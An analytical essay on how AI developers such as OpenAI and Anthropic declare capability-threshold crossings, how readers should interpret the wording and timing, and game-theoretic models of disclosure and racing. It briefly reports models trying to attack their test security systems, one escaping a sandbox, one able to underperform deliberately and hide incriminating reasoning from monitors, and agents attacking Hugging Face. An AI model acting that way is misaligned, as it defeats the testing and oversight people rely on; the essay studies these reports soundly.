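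Developers can make their wording more definite without pointing out the change. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. By August, it said it had "assessed" a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. "Assessed" suggests a finding, while "treating" suggests only a precaution.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets an early-warning line below each one. When a model crosses the early-warning line, the company investigates further and prepares safeguards. In spring 2025 it said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the early-warning line for cyberattacks, and that a model released in the next few months might reach the threshold. The two lines divide the scale into three bands, so outsiders can distinguish a model approaching the threshold from one far below it.

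Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said that without its safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. A reader told only that the threshold was "not crossed" would have missed this more worrying finding.

### What came with the label

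OpenAI's statement of 7 August is the closest of these to a pure coarse signal. OpenAI published it the day after reaching its conclusion. The statement contained the definition of Critical, the words "cannot rule out" and a list of precautions, but no scores. OpenAI said it was isolating the model's test environments, encrypting its weights more strongly and monitoring all its work as an agent. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

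Rivals learned from this that OpenAI thought a very high level of cyber ability might be within reach, but not how it had trained the model or which attacks had worked. Customers and governments could not judge how strong the evidence was, but they could see that OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to interrupt its work.

OpenAI added the evidence in its statement of 1 September, which gave benchmark scores and described two attacks from the expert-led tests. In one, a computer's browser opened a web file, and Astra escaped the sandbox meant to contain such an attack and took over the computer. In the other, it combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. These descriptions made "many hardened systems" somewhat more specific than the definition alone does. Rivals could also learn from them which kinds of target a model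 could defeat, though not how to build such a model.

Much of the remaining detail was about safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into giving cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These figures provide little evidence about whether Astra had reached Critical, but they help a regulator decide how worried to be and also help to sell the model.

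OpenAI disclosed some unflattering details in its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on 3 September. The company wrote that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, better at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

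That admission makes a future "no" harder to trust, because a model may score low by hiding its ability. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less likely to respect its restrictions in ordinary use, so testers should be more careful without dismissing every "no".

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's statements about the speed of its own research are the most complicated in the record, partly because it made them in a share prospectus. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

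#### The answer in August

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but the private version was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

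The main weakness of a single threshold in practice is that a true answer can mislead readers when the estimate is close to the line. Suppose a reader thought every speed-up from 1 to 3 was equally likely. After hearing "below 2", the reader would expect 1.5. If the private estimate was 1.97, the public answer was true but left the reader off by 0.47. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it would hardly have revealed more about Anthropic's methods.

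In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

#### The amendment of 2 November

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. The amendment added a passage on research speed to the section on risks. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates the passage at length. Anthropic made the following points:

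- It increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research, so its models could improve faster than it can develop, test and introduce safeguards for them.
- It had failed in the past to notice large increases in the speed of its research promptly, and might again notice one only afterwards.
- It might soon meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next models, not on its existing ones.
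- It had judged that no current model had crossed the line, but it was still assessing the underlying data.

Anthropic also wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this became technically possible. It was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of frontier development.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the English wording of the third point, which was that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is an expectation about the near future, so anyone who reported on 3 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold was wrong.

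#### The amendment of 10 November

Eight days later, Anthropic changed its answer in a second amendment, writing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It said it based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

The day before, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. In the system card (the technical document published with the model), the company said it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment concerns the progress Anthropic expects to make.

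According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian account that draws on Gizmodo, the policy calls for extra measures when Anthropic either observes or anticipates a doubling of its research speed. To use invented numbers, suppose that current models make Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast, and that it expects the next ones to raise this to 2.3. Anthropic could then answer "no" for its newest released model and "yes" for the threshold as a whole. Declaring the threshold "met" is therefore partly a forecast here, although most readers would take it as a measurement.

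On 5 November, between the two amendments, METR published its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. The simplest explanation for the change is that Anthropic finished assessing the data, which it had said on 2 November it was still doing. METR's publication is a less likely cause, because Anthropic had reviewed the report beforehand and already knew the findings.

#### How much a risk warning tells readers

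A prospectus is an unusual place for a threshold declaration. Omissions can lead to lawsuits, so a company's lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the first version of the prospectus spent 90 pages on risks, including the possibility that AI poses an "existential risk to humanity".

Because warnings are so common in these documents, a vague one is weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a developer has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold soon. If 95% of developers that are about to cross would write "may imminently meet", but 60% of the others would also write it to be safe, the warning raises the reader's estimate to only 61%.

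Lawyers don't add "we have determined that we have met this threshold" as a routine precaution. If 80% of developers that have met their threshold would write this, and only 5% of those that haven't, the estimate rises from 50% to 94%. The true rates are unknown, but this sentence is probably much stronger evidence than the first one. Investors could also sue Anthropic if it is false.

#### How the message changed on the way

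The two amendments are easy to confuse, and even careful accounts changed their meaning slightly. 凤凰网 published a full translation and summarised the first amendment as being about leaps in some models' abilities that staff did not notice, but the translated passage is about unnoticed increases in the speed of research. The article also treated the threshold as Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors and each generation speeds up the next. The threshold requires only that progress doubles, which can happen while people are still running the research.

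Playtech correctly reported that the answer had changed between the filings, and it warned that nobody had shown an AI system improving itself autonomously. But it wrote in a subheading that Anthropic had to introduce new safeguards before its listing, and in the text below only that the company had to consider them.

Anthropic could have prevented some of this by stating in one sentence that the threshold is a doubling of pace, that the finding is about expected progress, and that no released model has met it. Journalists who shorten a statement tend to drop whatever is in a separate document, and the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold was in the system card.

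### Why similar names mean different things

Each company defines its own thresholds, so labels from different developers may not be comparable, even though their names make them seem so. The table gives simplified versions of three of these thresholds, with the last column based on Google DeepMind's 2025 framework.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological weapons | CB-1 | High | A critical capability level |
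| Help with novel biological weapons | CB-2 | Critical | No separate level |
| AI speeding up AI research | Progress doubles | High: every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled engineer. Critical: full automation, or five times the 2024 speed for several months | Progress accelerates substantially |

The word "critical" causes the most confusion. OpenAI uses it for the upper of its two levels, while Google DeepMind calls every threshold a critical capability level, including some that are closer to OpenAI's High. If both companies announced that a model was "critical" in biology, OpenAI's model would probably be the stronger one.

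The thresholds for research speed could mislead readers about which company is ahead. Suppose Anthropic's research runs at 2.2 times its old pace and OpenAI's at 4 times. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, while OpenAI would still be short of Critical on the speed test. A headline reporting only those two results would wrongly suggest that Anthropic was ahead. The companies may also use different starting dates and measures of progress, so even the two speeds might not be comparable.

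Two equally capable models can receive different labels because their developers test them differently. One company may count a refusal as a sign of ability and another as a failure, and companies give their models different tools and amounts of time. A developer that looks harder for dangerous abilities will find more of them, so its model may appear more dangerous than an equally capable one that was tested less strictly.

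Two steps would make the labels easier to compare without requiring developers to reveal exact scores. Developers could run one shared test alongside their own and announce whether the model passed a common mark. An evaluator that sees several companies' data could publish a rough conversion table, showing, for instance, that OpenAI's High in biology corresponds to CB-1. Until then, comparing one company's labels over time is safer than comparing labels between companies, provided the company has kept its definitions the same.

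### When a developer moves its own line

Anthropic has changed its thresholds over time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and by 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A reader who compares a spring answer about whether a model has crossed a threshold with an autumn one therefore has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

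Some policy revisions have come shortly before the revised requirements took effect. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised its policy to narrow the group of insiders against whom ASL-3 security had to protect the model's weights. This may have been a sensible correction to an unrealistic standard, but the timing made it harder for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic made the change for that reason or for convenience.

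A company can also keep its threshold and change what happens when a model crosses it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the older policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause development. Version 3.0 weakened that commitment, partly by making it depend on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is. OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold may therefore have different consequences a year later, even if the model's abilities and the wording of the threshold are the same.

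A threshold may need revising because its definition, written before anyone had seen a capable model, turns out to be untestable, or because its test has become too easy. But if a developer measures a speed-up of 1.97 and can set the threshold anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, it can choose whether to declare the threshold crossed. It will prefer a low threshold if customers reward that declaration, and a high one if the declaration brings duties.

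When a developer changes a threshold's definition, it could reassure outsiders by reporting whether the model has crossed the threshold under both the old and the new definition. It could also delay the change until it has announced the result for any model already in testing. Each step reveals at most one extra bit of information and makes it much harder to choose a definition to suit a known result.

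### What followed the declarations, and what they caused

No published study seems to have estimated the effect of a threshold declaration. The developers' own actions are the easiest to explain. OpenAI's policy requires certain safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI said it tightened its controls because of its findings about Astra. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but it did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra was not involved in that attack. Counting the pause as a result of the Critical label would exaggerate the label's effect.

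#### Governments

The reason for the strongest government action in the record is unclear. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had published an essay on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. But the department cited only undefined national security concerns, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with parts of the security establishment. The order may have been a response to the essay, the models' abilities, that dispute or something not yet public.

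If declarations lead to such orders, developers will have a strong reason to stop making them. Losing every foreign customer for a leading model would probably cost a developer more than most of the safeguards in its own policy. A government that wants honest declarations should therefore explain the basis for any such order, so that other developers can see whether the developer was punished for being candid.

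#### Rival developers

Rivals have responded more clearly to calls for a slowdown than to threshold labels. Eleven days after OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

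The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) presents the essay as a response to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The resignation is a more direct cause of the essay's timing than the Astra announcement, though the announcement may have contributed. No rival is known to have started or abandoned a project because of a threshold label, but a rival that did would have little reason to say so.

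#### The Chinese press

The article on 凤凰网 is one example of how the November declaration reached Chinese readers. It noted that sceptics would see a prospectus as partly promotional, but pointed to Claude's progress that year in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. It concluded that people should take Anthropic's judgement seriously and make rules to match. It didn't present the news as a reason for China to race.

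The article shows that foreign readers can receive the full text within a day, including the admission that Anthropic had overlooked earlier increases in speed. A developer therefore can't expect to give investors at home and rivals abroad different impressions. A single article can't establish what Chinese developers or officials thought, and both have other sources of information.

#### Markets

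Anthropic's listing looks at first like a good test of the market's reaction. On 10 November, the same day as the second amendment, the company offered its shares at $70 to $78. It set the final price at $83 on 18 November, and the shares opened at $111.50 the next day (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

But investors also had a lot of other information, including the price range and new financial results in the same amendment. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, and that Anthropic had released two new models the day before. The bankers who chose the range also knew about the threshold finding, so the later rise to $83 doesn't isolate the finding's effect.

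It is better to compare the offer price with expectations from before either amendment. When Anthropic first published the prospectus, KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) cited reports that the company might be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* calculates that the final offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. This was the bottom of the earlier range, so there is no sign that the declarations raised the offer price dramatically. They might still have prevented a fall, since enthusiasm for AI shares had weakened in the weeks before.

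Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly on 2 or 10 November, so a researcher cannot use the usual method of measuring how the share price moves in the hours after an announcement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) instead used betting markets on the company's value to estimate that disappointing revenue figures in October had reduced it by about 4%. A researcher could examine the same markets on the two November dates, but would still have to separate the effect of one sentence about a threshold from the effect of everything else in the filings.

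### Marketing and its costs

Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called Anthropic's June essay "great marketing". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also reported scepticism about it.

The motive was stronger in November. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, so a 1% higher share price was worth about $800 million. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company would lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, declaring that the threshold has been met also tells investors that the plan is working.

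But Mowshowitz mainly complains that the first version played the danger down, writing that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. A developer that simply wanted to exaggerate its progress would have published "roughly two" in August, when its private estimate would have supported it. The understatement fits better with a wish to avoid duties or alarm, which is a different reason for doubt.

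The main evidence on the other side is that OpenAI accepted a slower and less useful product. It restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities and warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work. It also monitored all of the model's external work with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". These measures would have been a strange choice for a company that didn't believe its own finding.

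OpenAI's policy requires the safeguards once it makes the finding, whether or not it announces the result. The burden of those safeguards is therefore evidence that OpenAI applied the label sincerely, but it does not prove that OpenAI announced the finding for the public's benefit, since the announcement could also have been good publicity. The announcement is useful to outsiders mainly because they can now complain if the safeguards disappear.

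Declarations also create legal risks. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A company's own statement that a model has crossed a danger threshold could help such plaintiffs prove what it knew. OpenAI has meanwhile given up on raising money through a public listing this year, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety. It is unclear how much the Astra declaration contributed to those concerns, which also grew out of the Hugging Face attack.

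Anthropic made its largest sacrifice after it sold its shares. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Later that month, he announced that it had slowed the development of new models by six weeks, with a review in January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei said the slowdown was not a response to any incident.

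If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its old pace, a complete six-week halt would set it back by 12 weeks of progress at the old rate. A company that falsely claimed the same speedup would lose only six. A slowdown alone is therefore weak evidence of a speedup, for the same reason that the delay of Astra is.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the year to September 2027 under its computing and infrastructure commitments, according to Observer. If the slowdown left a tenth of that capacity unused for six weeks, it would waste about $800 million, about as much as a 1% higher share price would have brought in. The waste could be much lower, because Anthropic can use the capacity to serve customers or for safety research.

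In a comparison quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Amodei said that AI was letting a company that used to drive at 60 miles an hour drive at 200, and that Anthropic might choose 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models more carefully. With that slowdown, Anthropic would be moving at less than half the possible speed but still 50% faster than before.

The accusation of marketing is most convincing for the June essay, which was tied to neither a safeguard nor a finding about a particular model. It is weakest for Astra, because OpenAI published evidence of what Astra could do against named kinds of target and restricted the product it was trying to sell. Anthropic's November declaration falls between them. It was specific and legally risky, but it relied on forecasts and on data that only METR had seen, and Anthropic made it nine days before its shares began trading. January's review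 will be a better test of Anthropic's sincerity, because extending the slowdown then would cost the company money and could no longer raise the price of the share offering.

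## Timing a series of announcements

A rival can estimate how fast a developer is progressing by comparing the dates of several announcements, even if the developer never publishes a score. The developer can make this estimate less accurate by waiting before it announces, but then anyone who needs to prepare for the model gets less warning.

### From dates to speed

Suppose a developer's capability on some index rises by an average of *μ* points a year, with random variation around that trend. The volatility *σ* is the typical distance from the trend after one year, and after *t* years the typical distance is *σ*√*t*. If two thresholds are *d* points apart, the average time between crossing them is

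*d*/*μ*.

Around that time, the developer is typically *σ*√(*d*/*μ*) points ahead of or behind the trend. Dividing this by *μ* turns it into time, and dividing again by the average gives the relative spread of the interval:

*σ*/√(*μd*).

With thresholds 10 points apart, a trend of 15 points a year and a volatility of 3, the average interval is 10/15 of a year, or eight months. The relative spread is 3/√150, or about 25%, so intervals of six to ten months would be normal.

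A rival can estimate the speed of progress from the time between announcements. If it knows that the thresholds are 10 points apart and sees an interval of eight months, it can estimate the speed at 15 points a year, with an error of about 25%. Over 40 points, the error falls to about 12%.

If the pace is constant, thresholds between the first and the last don't improve this estimate, because the total distance and total time already contain all the information about the average pace. But they can show that the pace has changed. If the developer covers one stretch of 10 points in eight months and the next in four, it has very likely sped up. If the second stretch takes six months instead, the difference could easily be luck.

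A rival that already knows the speed, perhaps from a published estimate such as METR's for Anthropic, can use a single date to predict the next one. If the developer in the example doubled its pace, the rival would expect the next 10 points to take four months.

### The 208 days from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. It said 183 days later that it could not rule out Critical, and it confirmed Critical after 208 days.

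The 183-day interval is the better measure of progress because the statements at its start and end were both precautionary. OpenAI spent the other 25 days gathering evidence and running more evaluations of Astra, so that interval mostly measures how long the testing took.

Neither interval reveals OpenAI's speed, because OpenAI defines the two levels only in words and nobody knows how far apart they are.

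| Assumed distance from High to Critical | Implied speed over 183 days | Implied speed over 208 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points a year | 9 points a year |
| 10 points | 20 points a year | 18 points a year |
| 20 points | 40 points a year | 35 points a year |

The dates also show only roughly when OpenAI's models crossed the thresholds. Capability jumps with each new model, which may land well past a threshold. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the interval includes time when work was slower than usual.

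A third threshold would not solve the problem, because it would add a second unknown distance along with the second interval. OpenAI also has no cyber level above Critical.

A second developer on the same scale would help more, because the unknown distance between levels cancels out when comparing their speeds. If another company went from High to Critical in 104 days, it was moving about twice as fast as OpenAI. But with only one interval for each company, luck can produce large differences. At the volatility in the example, the error in such a ratio is about 35%.

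With two developers and three thresholds, observers could also check whether the developers' relative pace is steady. Suppose one developer takes 208 days to get from the first threshold to the second and 150 days to get from the second to the third, while the other takes 312 and 225. The second developer takes one and a half times as long in both cases, so their relative pace is steady. If the second developer had instead taken 312 days and then 150, one of the two would probably have changed speed, but observers couldn't tell which from the dates alone.

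Developers don't currently share thresholds, so nobody can make this comparison. But a developer can accidentally supply the missing distance if it publishes a general index score for the models it places at High and Critical, because a rival can use the difference between the scores as an estimate of *d*.

### How silence becomes informative

In the basic unravelling argument, the audience immediately draws a conclusion from silence, but when capability grows over time, it can infer little from silence until an announcement is due.

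Suppose a developer has just announced that it crossed a threshold, and the next threshold is 10 points higher. The rival thinks the developer is equally likely to be improving by 15 or 7.5 points a year, and believes the developer would announce the next crossing immediately.

| Months without an announcement | Chance that the developer is the faster type |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 14% |
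| 12 | 5% |

After four months, even a fast developer would almost never have reached the next threshold, so the rival learns almost nothing from the lack of an announcement. By the end of the year, a fast developer would have crossed it 96% of the time, so a rival that has still heard no announcement is nearly sure it faces a slow one.

This inference depends on how confident the rival is that the developer would announce a crossing. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer would hide it, then after 12 months of silence the rival still puts the chance that the developer is fast at 28%, not 5%.

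A developer that always announces promptly gives up some freedom to stay quiet later. If it hides one threshold crossing, a rival will probably conclude that it has slowed down. That may suit a developer that wants its rivals to relax, but not one trying to impress customers. A developer that has announced irregularly reveals less by staying silent, but it also can't use silence to reassure anyone that nothing has happened.

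### Statements about future models

Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves, so a statement that it passed a threshold may add little. A statement about an unreleased model gives them information earlier, when they can't easily get it elsewhere. OpenAI's first published warning about Astra came 27 days before the model's launch.

A statement about an older model also leaves the rival unsure how much the developer has improved since. Suppose a developer improves by about 15 points a year, and a rival knows this rate to within 25%. The rival learns that a model finished six months ago only just reached a certain line. The developer is probably now about 7.5 points above the line, but the error in this estimate is nearly 3 points. If the developer had announced this on the day it finished the model, the rival would have known the developer's current level immediately.

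A forecast can also reveal speed. Suppose a developer crossed one threshold three months ago and says it expects to cross the next, 10 points higher, within another three months. A rival that believes this can infer that the developer expects to average at least 20 points a year. The rival learns this before the second crossing, and the estimate reflects what the developer knows about its own training runs.

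Forecasts are easier to get wrong or exaggerate than test results, so a careful rival will discount them. A vague one, such as Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, also leaves the rival to guess what "imminently" means. But early notice is often the purpose of such a statement. The same 27 days of notice that help rivals also help companies that need to repair their software before Astra-like models become common.

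### When a developer gains by waiting

A developer may delay an announcement for reasons other than secrecy. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a firm that knows other relevant news will soon become public. Disclosure is irreversible, so a firm that discloses before that news comes out gives up the chance that the news will make it look even better.

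Suppose an agency would pay $5 million this month for a model whose developer stays silent. Next month, an independent laboratory will publish tests of similar models, with good and bad results equally likely. If the developer is still silent, good results would raise the price to $8 million and bad results would lower it to $2 million. The developer can prove that its model is worth *x* million dollars, and it cares equally about the price in both months.

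If it discloses now, it gets *x* in each month, or 2*x* in total. If it waits, it gets 5 now. Next month it gets 8 after good news, or it discloses after bad news and gets *x*. Waiting is therefore worth

5 + (8 + *x*)/2,

which is more than 2*x* whenever *x* is below 6. Without the coming tests, the developer would disclose anything worth more than $5 million. With them, developers whose models are worth between $5 million and $6 million wait.

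Developers with models worth between $2 million and $6 million all disclose immediately if the news is bad, but stay silent and benefit from the higher price if it is good, so announcements cluster after bad news. Acharya adds that firms may disclose nothing voluntarily in the period before public news, and calls this an "information blackout".

For AI, the public news could be a disappointing launch by a competitor that makes customers doubt the whole field. If several developers then announce modest results in the same week, the timing isn't good evidence of a sudden burst of progress, because they may have had those results for months. OpenAI's August warning doesn't fit this pattern well. It came a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion only the night before.

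#### Why later news can look better

Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not Only What but Also When*, find that an audience may react more favourably to the same result if it comes out later, which is another reason to wait. This is surprising because early disclosure seems like what someone with nothing to hide would do.

In their model, a manager may learn two results over two periods, and the audience can't see when the manager learned either. Suppose a developer runs one test in cybersecurity and one in biology. In each of two quarters, it has an even chance of getting each result it doesn't yet have. By the end of the second quarter, it has published only a strong cyber result, and its audience has to guess the biology score. Based on the cyber result alone, the audience would consider every biology score from 0 to 1 equally likely.

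If the developer published the cyber result in the first quarter, the audience thinks it may have been hiding a biology score too low to help. The average biology score consistent with that belief is 0.33, and the developer would hide any score below 0.33.

Now suppose the developer published the cyber result in the second quarter because it had only just obtained it. If it had already had its biology result in the first quarter, it would have had nothing better to publish, so suppose it would have published any biology score above 0.1. It published nothing that quarter, so either it didn't have a biology result yet or the score was below 0.1. This rules out many of the mediocre scores it might otherwise have been hiding and makes it more likely that the biology test isn't finished. The audience's estimate rises to 0.37.

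The benefit in this example is small, and it disappears if the developer publishes the date it got each result. Readers should ask for those dates, because publishing them removes one reason to delay.

Guttman and colleagues also predict that managers disclose earlier when they care more about the near-term share price, for example because they are about to sell shares. Anthropic's two amendments in the weeks before its listing fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because securities law gave Anthropic a separate reason to disclose.

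In both models, the hidden information doesn't change once the firm has it, but an AI developer's capability keeps growing. Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2022) study a case closer to AI development, in which a firm's value follows a random walk and its manager learns the value only in some periods. A disclosure then gradually goes out of date, so an old "yes" becomes a less accurate guide to what a developer can do now.

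#### Alerts that arrive late on purpose

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) asks how someone who watches events unfold should send messages over time to influence another person. In his main example, an office worker stops working to check her email once she is confident enough that a new one has arrived. Her employer wants her to keep working and can choose when her computer beeps.

The same problem arises if a rival will launch a crash programme once it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that a developer has a model past some threshold. Suppose the developer wants to delay this as long as possible, and models past the threshold arrive at random, one every ten months on average. Ely's formulas then give the average time before the rival acts under different disclosure rules, assuming the rival knows which rule the developer is using.

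| Rule | Average time before the rival acts |
|---|---|
| Never announce | 6.9 months |
| Announce each passing model at once | 10 months |
| Announce each passing model with a probability of 80% | 11.7 months |
| Announce each passing model 6.9 months late | 16.9 months |

If the developer never announces anything, the rival's suspicion that a passing model exists reaches 50% after 6.9 months, and the rival then acts whether or not there is one. If the developer announces every passing model immediately, the rival can infer from silence that none exists, so it waits until it hears of one. Among random rules, announcing each passing model with a probability of 80% is about the best.

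The delayed rule works even better. During the first 6.9 months, the rival hears nothing and its suspicion rises to 50%. After that, as long as there is no announcement, the rival knows that no model had passed as of 6.9 months earlier, so it is unsure only about the most recent 6.9 months. Its suspicion stays at exactly 50%, and it does nothing until the announcement comes.

The developer has to commit to the delay in advance, because once it has a passing model it would prefer to stay silent for longer. A fixed delay also works only if crossings are equally likely at any time. If capability grows steadily, a crossing becomes more likely as its expected date approaches, and the developer would have to shorten the delay to keep suspicion from rising.

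The drawback for the receiver is that it learns of every passing model 6.9 months late. If the receiver is a regulator that has to respond to dangerous models, the rule that is best for the developer leaves the public unprotected during that time.

#### Hiding progress during a race

A developer may also hide an intermediate discovery because a rival would change its research after hearing of it. In their work on strategic concealment in innovation races, Kim and Poggi model firms that can either build a product with existing technology or look for a faster method first. They find that firms hide the discovery of a faster method when the prize for winning is large enough, and that this concealment slows innovation overall.

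Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold reveals less than publishing the method, but rivals can still infer from it that a better method is worth looking for. Developers therefore probably have the strongest incentive to hide unexpected crossings, which are also the ones regulators most need to hear about.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A rival's ability to estimate a developer's speed, which has so far counted as a drawback, can be a benefit if both would like to slow down but neither wants to do so alone.

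In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at a constant speed until they stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Beyond some point, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and find it best to stop too. If news of a stop takes a random time to arrive, the outcome depends on the average delay. When the delay is very long, both firms may race until the disaster happens, because neither expects the other to respond in time. When it is fairly short, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under an added condition on profits, the average distance they go past the limit is then at most proportional to the average delay.

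Faster news can make firms less willing to stop first when each thinks the other might never stop. Somewhat faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so firms that would have stopped without proof may now wait for it. Stopping first becomes safe again only when the news is faster still.

Threshold dates are a very slow way to learn that a developer has paused. Suppose a developer normally gains 15 points a year and has 10 points to go before the next threshold, and a rival thinks there is an even chance that the developer stopped right after its last announcement. After eight months without another announcement, the rival is only 69% sure that the developer stopped, and after about a year it is 97% sure. A developer that wants others to match its pause would do much better to announce the pause and let an outside evaluator confirm it.

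In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down without stopping, and rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a fixed delay. Two firms may agree to move only as fast as safety research allows. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains a lead before the other can respond. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work.

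The firms keep to the agreement regardless of the lag if the risk of disaster is high enough, and break it regardless of the lag if the risk is low enough. In between, they keep to it only if the lag is below some limit. A reporting delay that hides a developer's speed may therefore also remove its rival's reason for restraint.

Openness looks worse in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because rivals that learn they are close take less care. But firms in that model choose their level of care only once, so they can't reward each other's restraint. Openness about speed is most useful when developers can watch each other over a long period and have already shown some willingness to slow down.

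### What quarterly reporting would have hidden

Suppose OpenAI had reported its cyber levels only on the last day of each quarter. It would have announced High on 31 March, 54 days later than it did. Its statement that it could not rule out Critical and its confirmation would both have waited until 30 September. By then the statement would have served no purpose, so OpenAI would have published only the confirmation. The warning would have come 27 days after Astra launched on 3 September.

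A rival would have seen the two reports 183 days apart, but would have known only that OpenAI reached High sometime in the first quarter and Critical sometime in the third. The true interval could have been anywhere from 92 to 272 days. If the levels were 10 points apart, OpenAI's speed would have been between 13 and 40 points a year.

This range makes quarterly reporting look more secretive than it is, because the extremes are unlikely. If a crossing is equally likely on any day of the quarter, its date has a typical error of 26 days, and the interval between two crossings has a typical error of 37 days. In the original example, with an average interval of eight months, random variation in progress already produces a spread of about 60 days. The two combine to

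√(60² + 37²) = 70 days,

or 29% of the interval. Without the quarterly schedule, the figure was 25%.

| Reporting | Average delay | Spread of the interval a rival sees |
|---|---|---|
| At once | None | 25% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 25% |
| Quarterly | 46 days | 29% |
| Yearly | 6 months | 66% |

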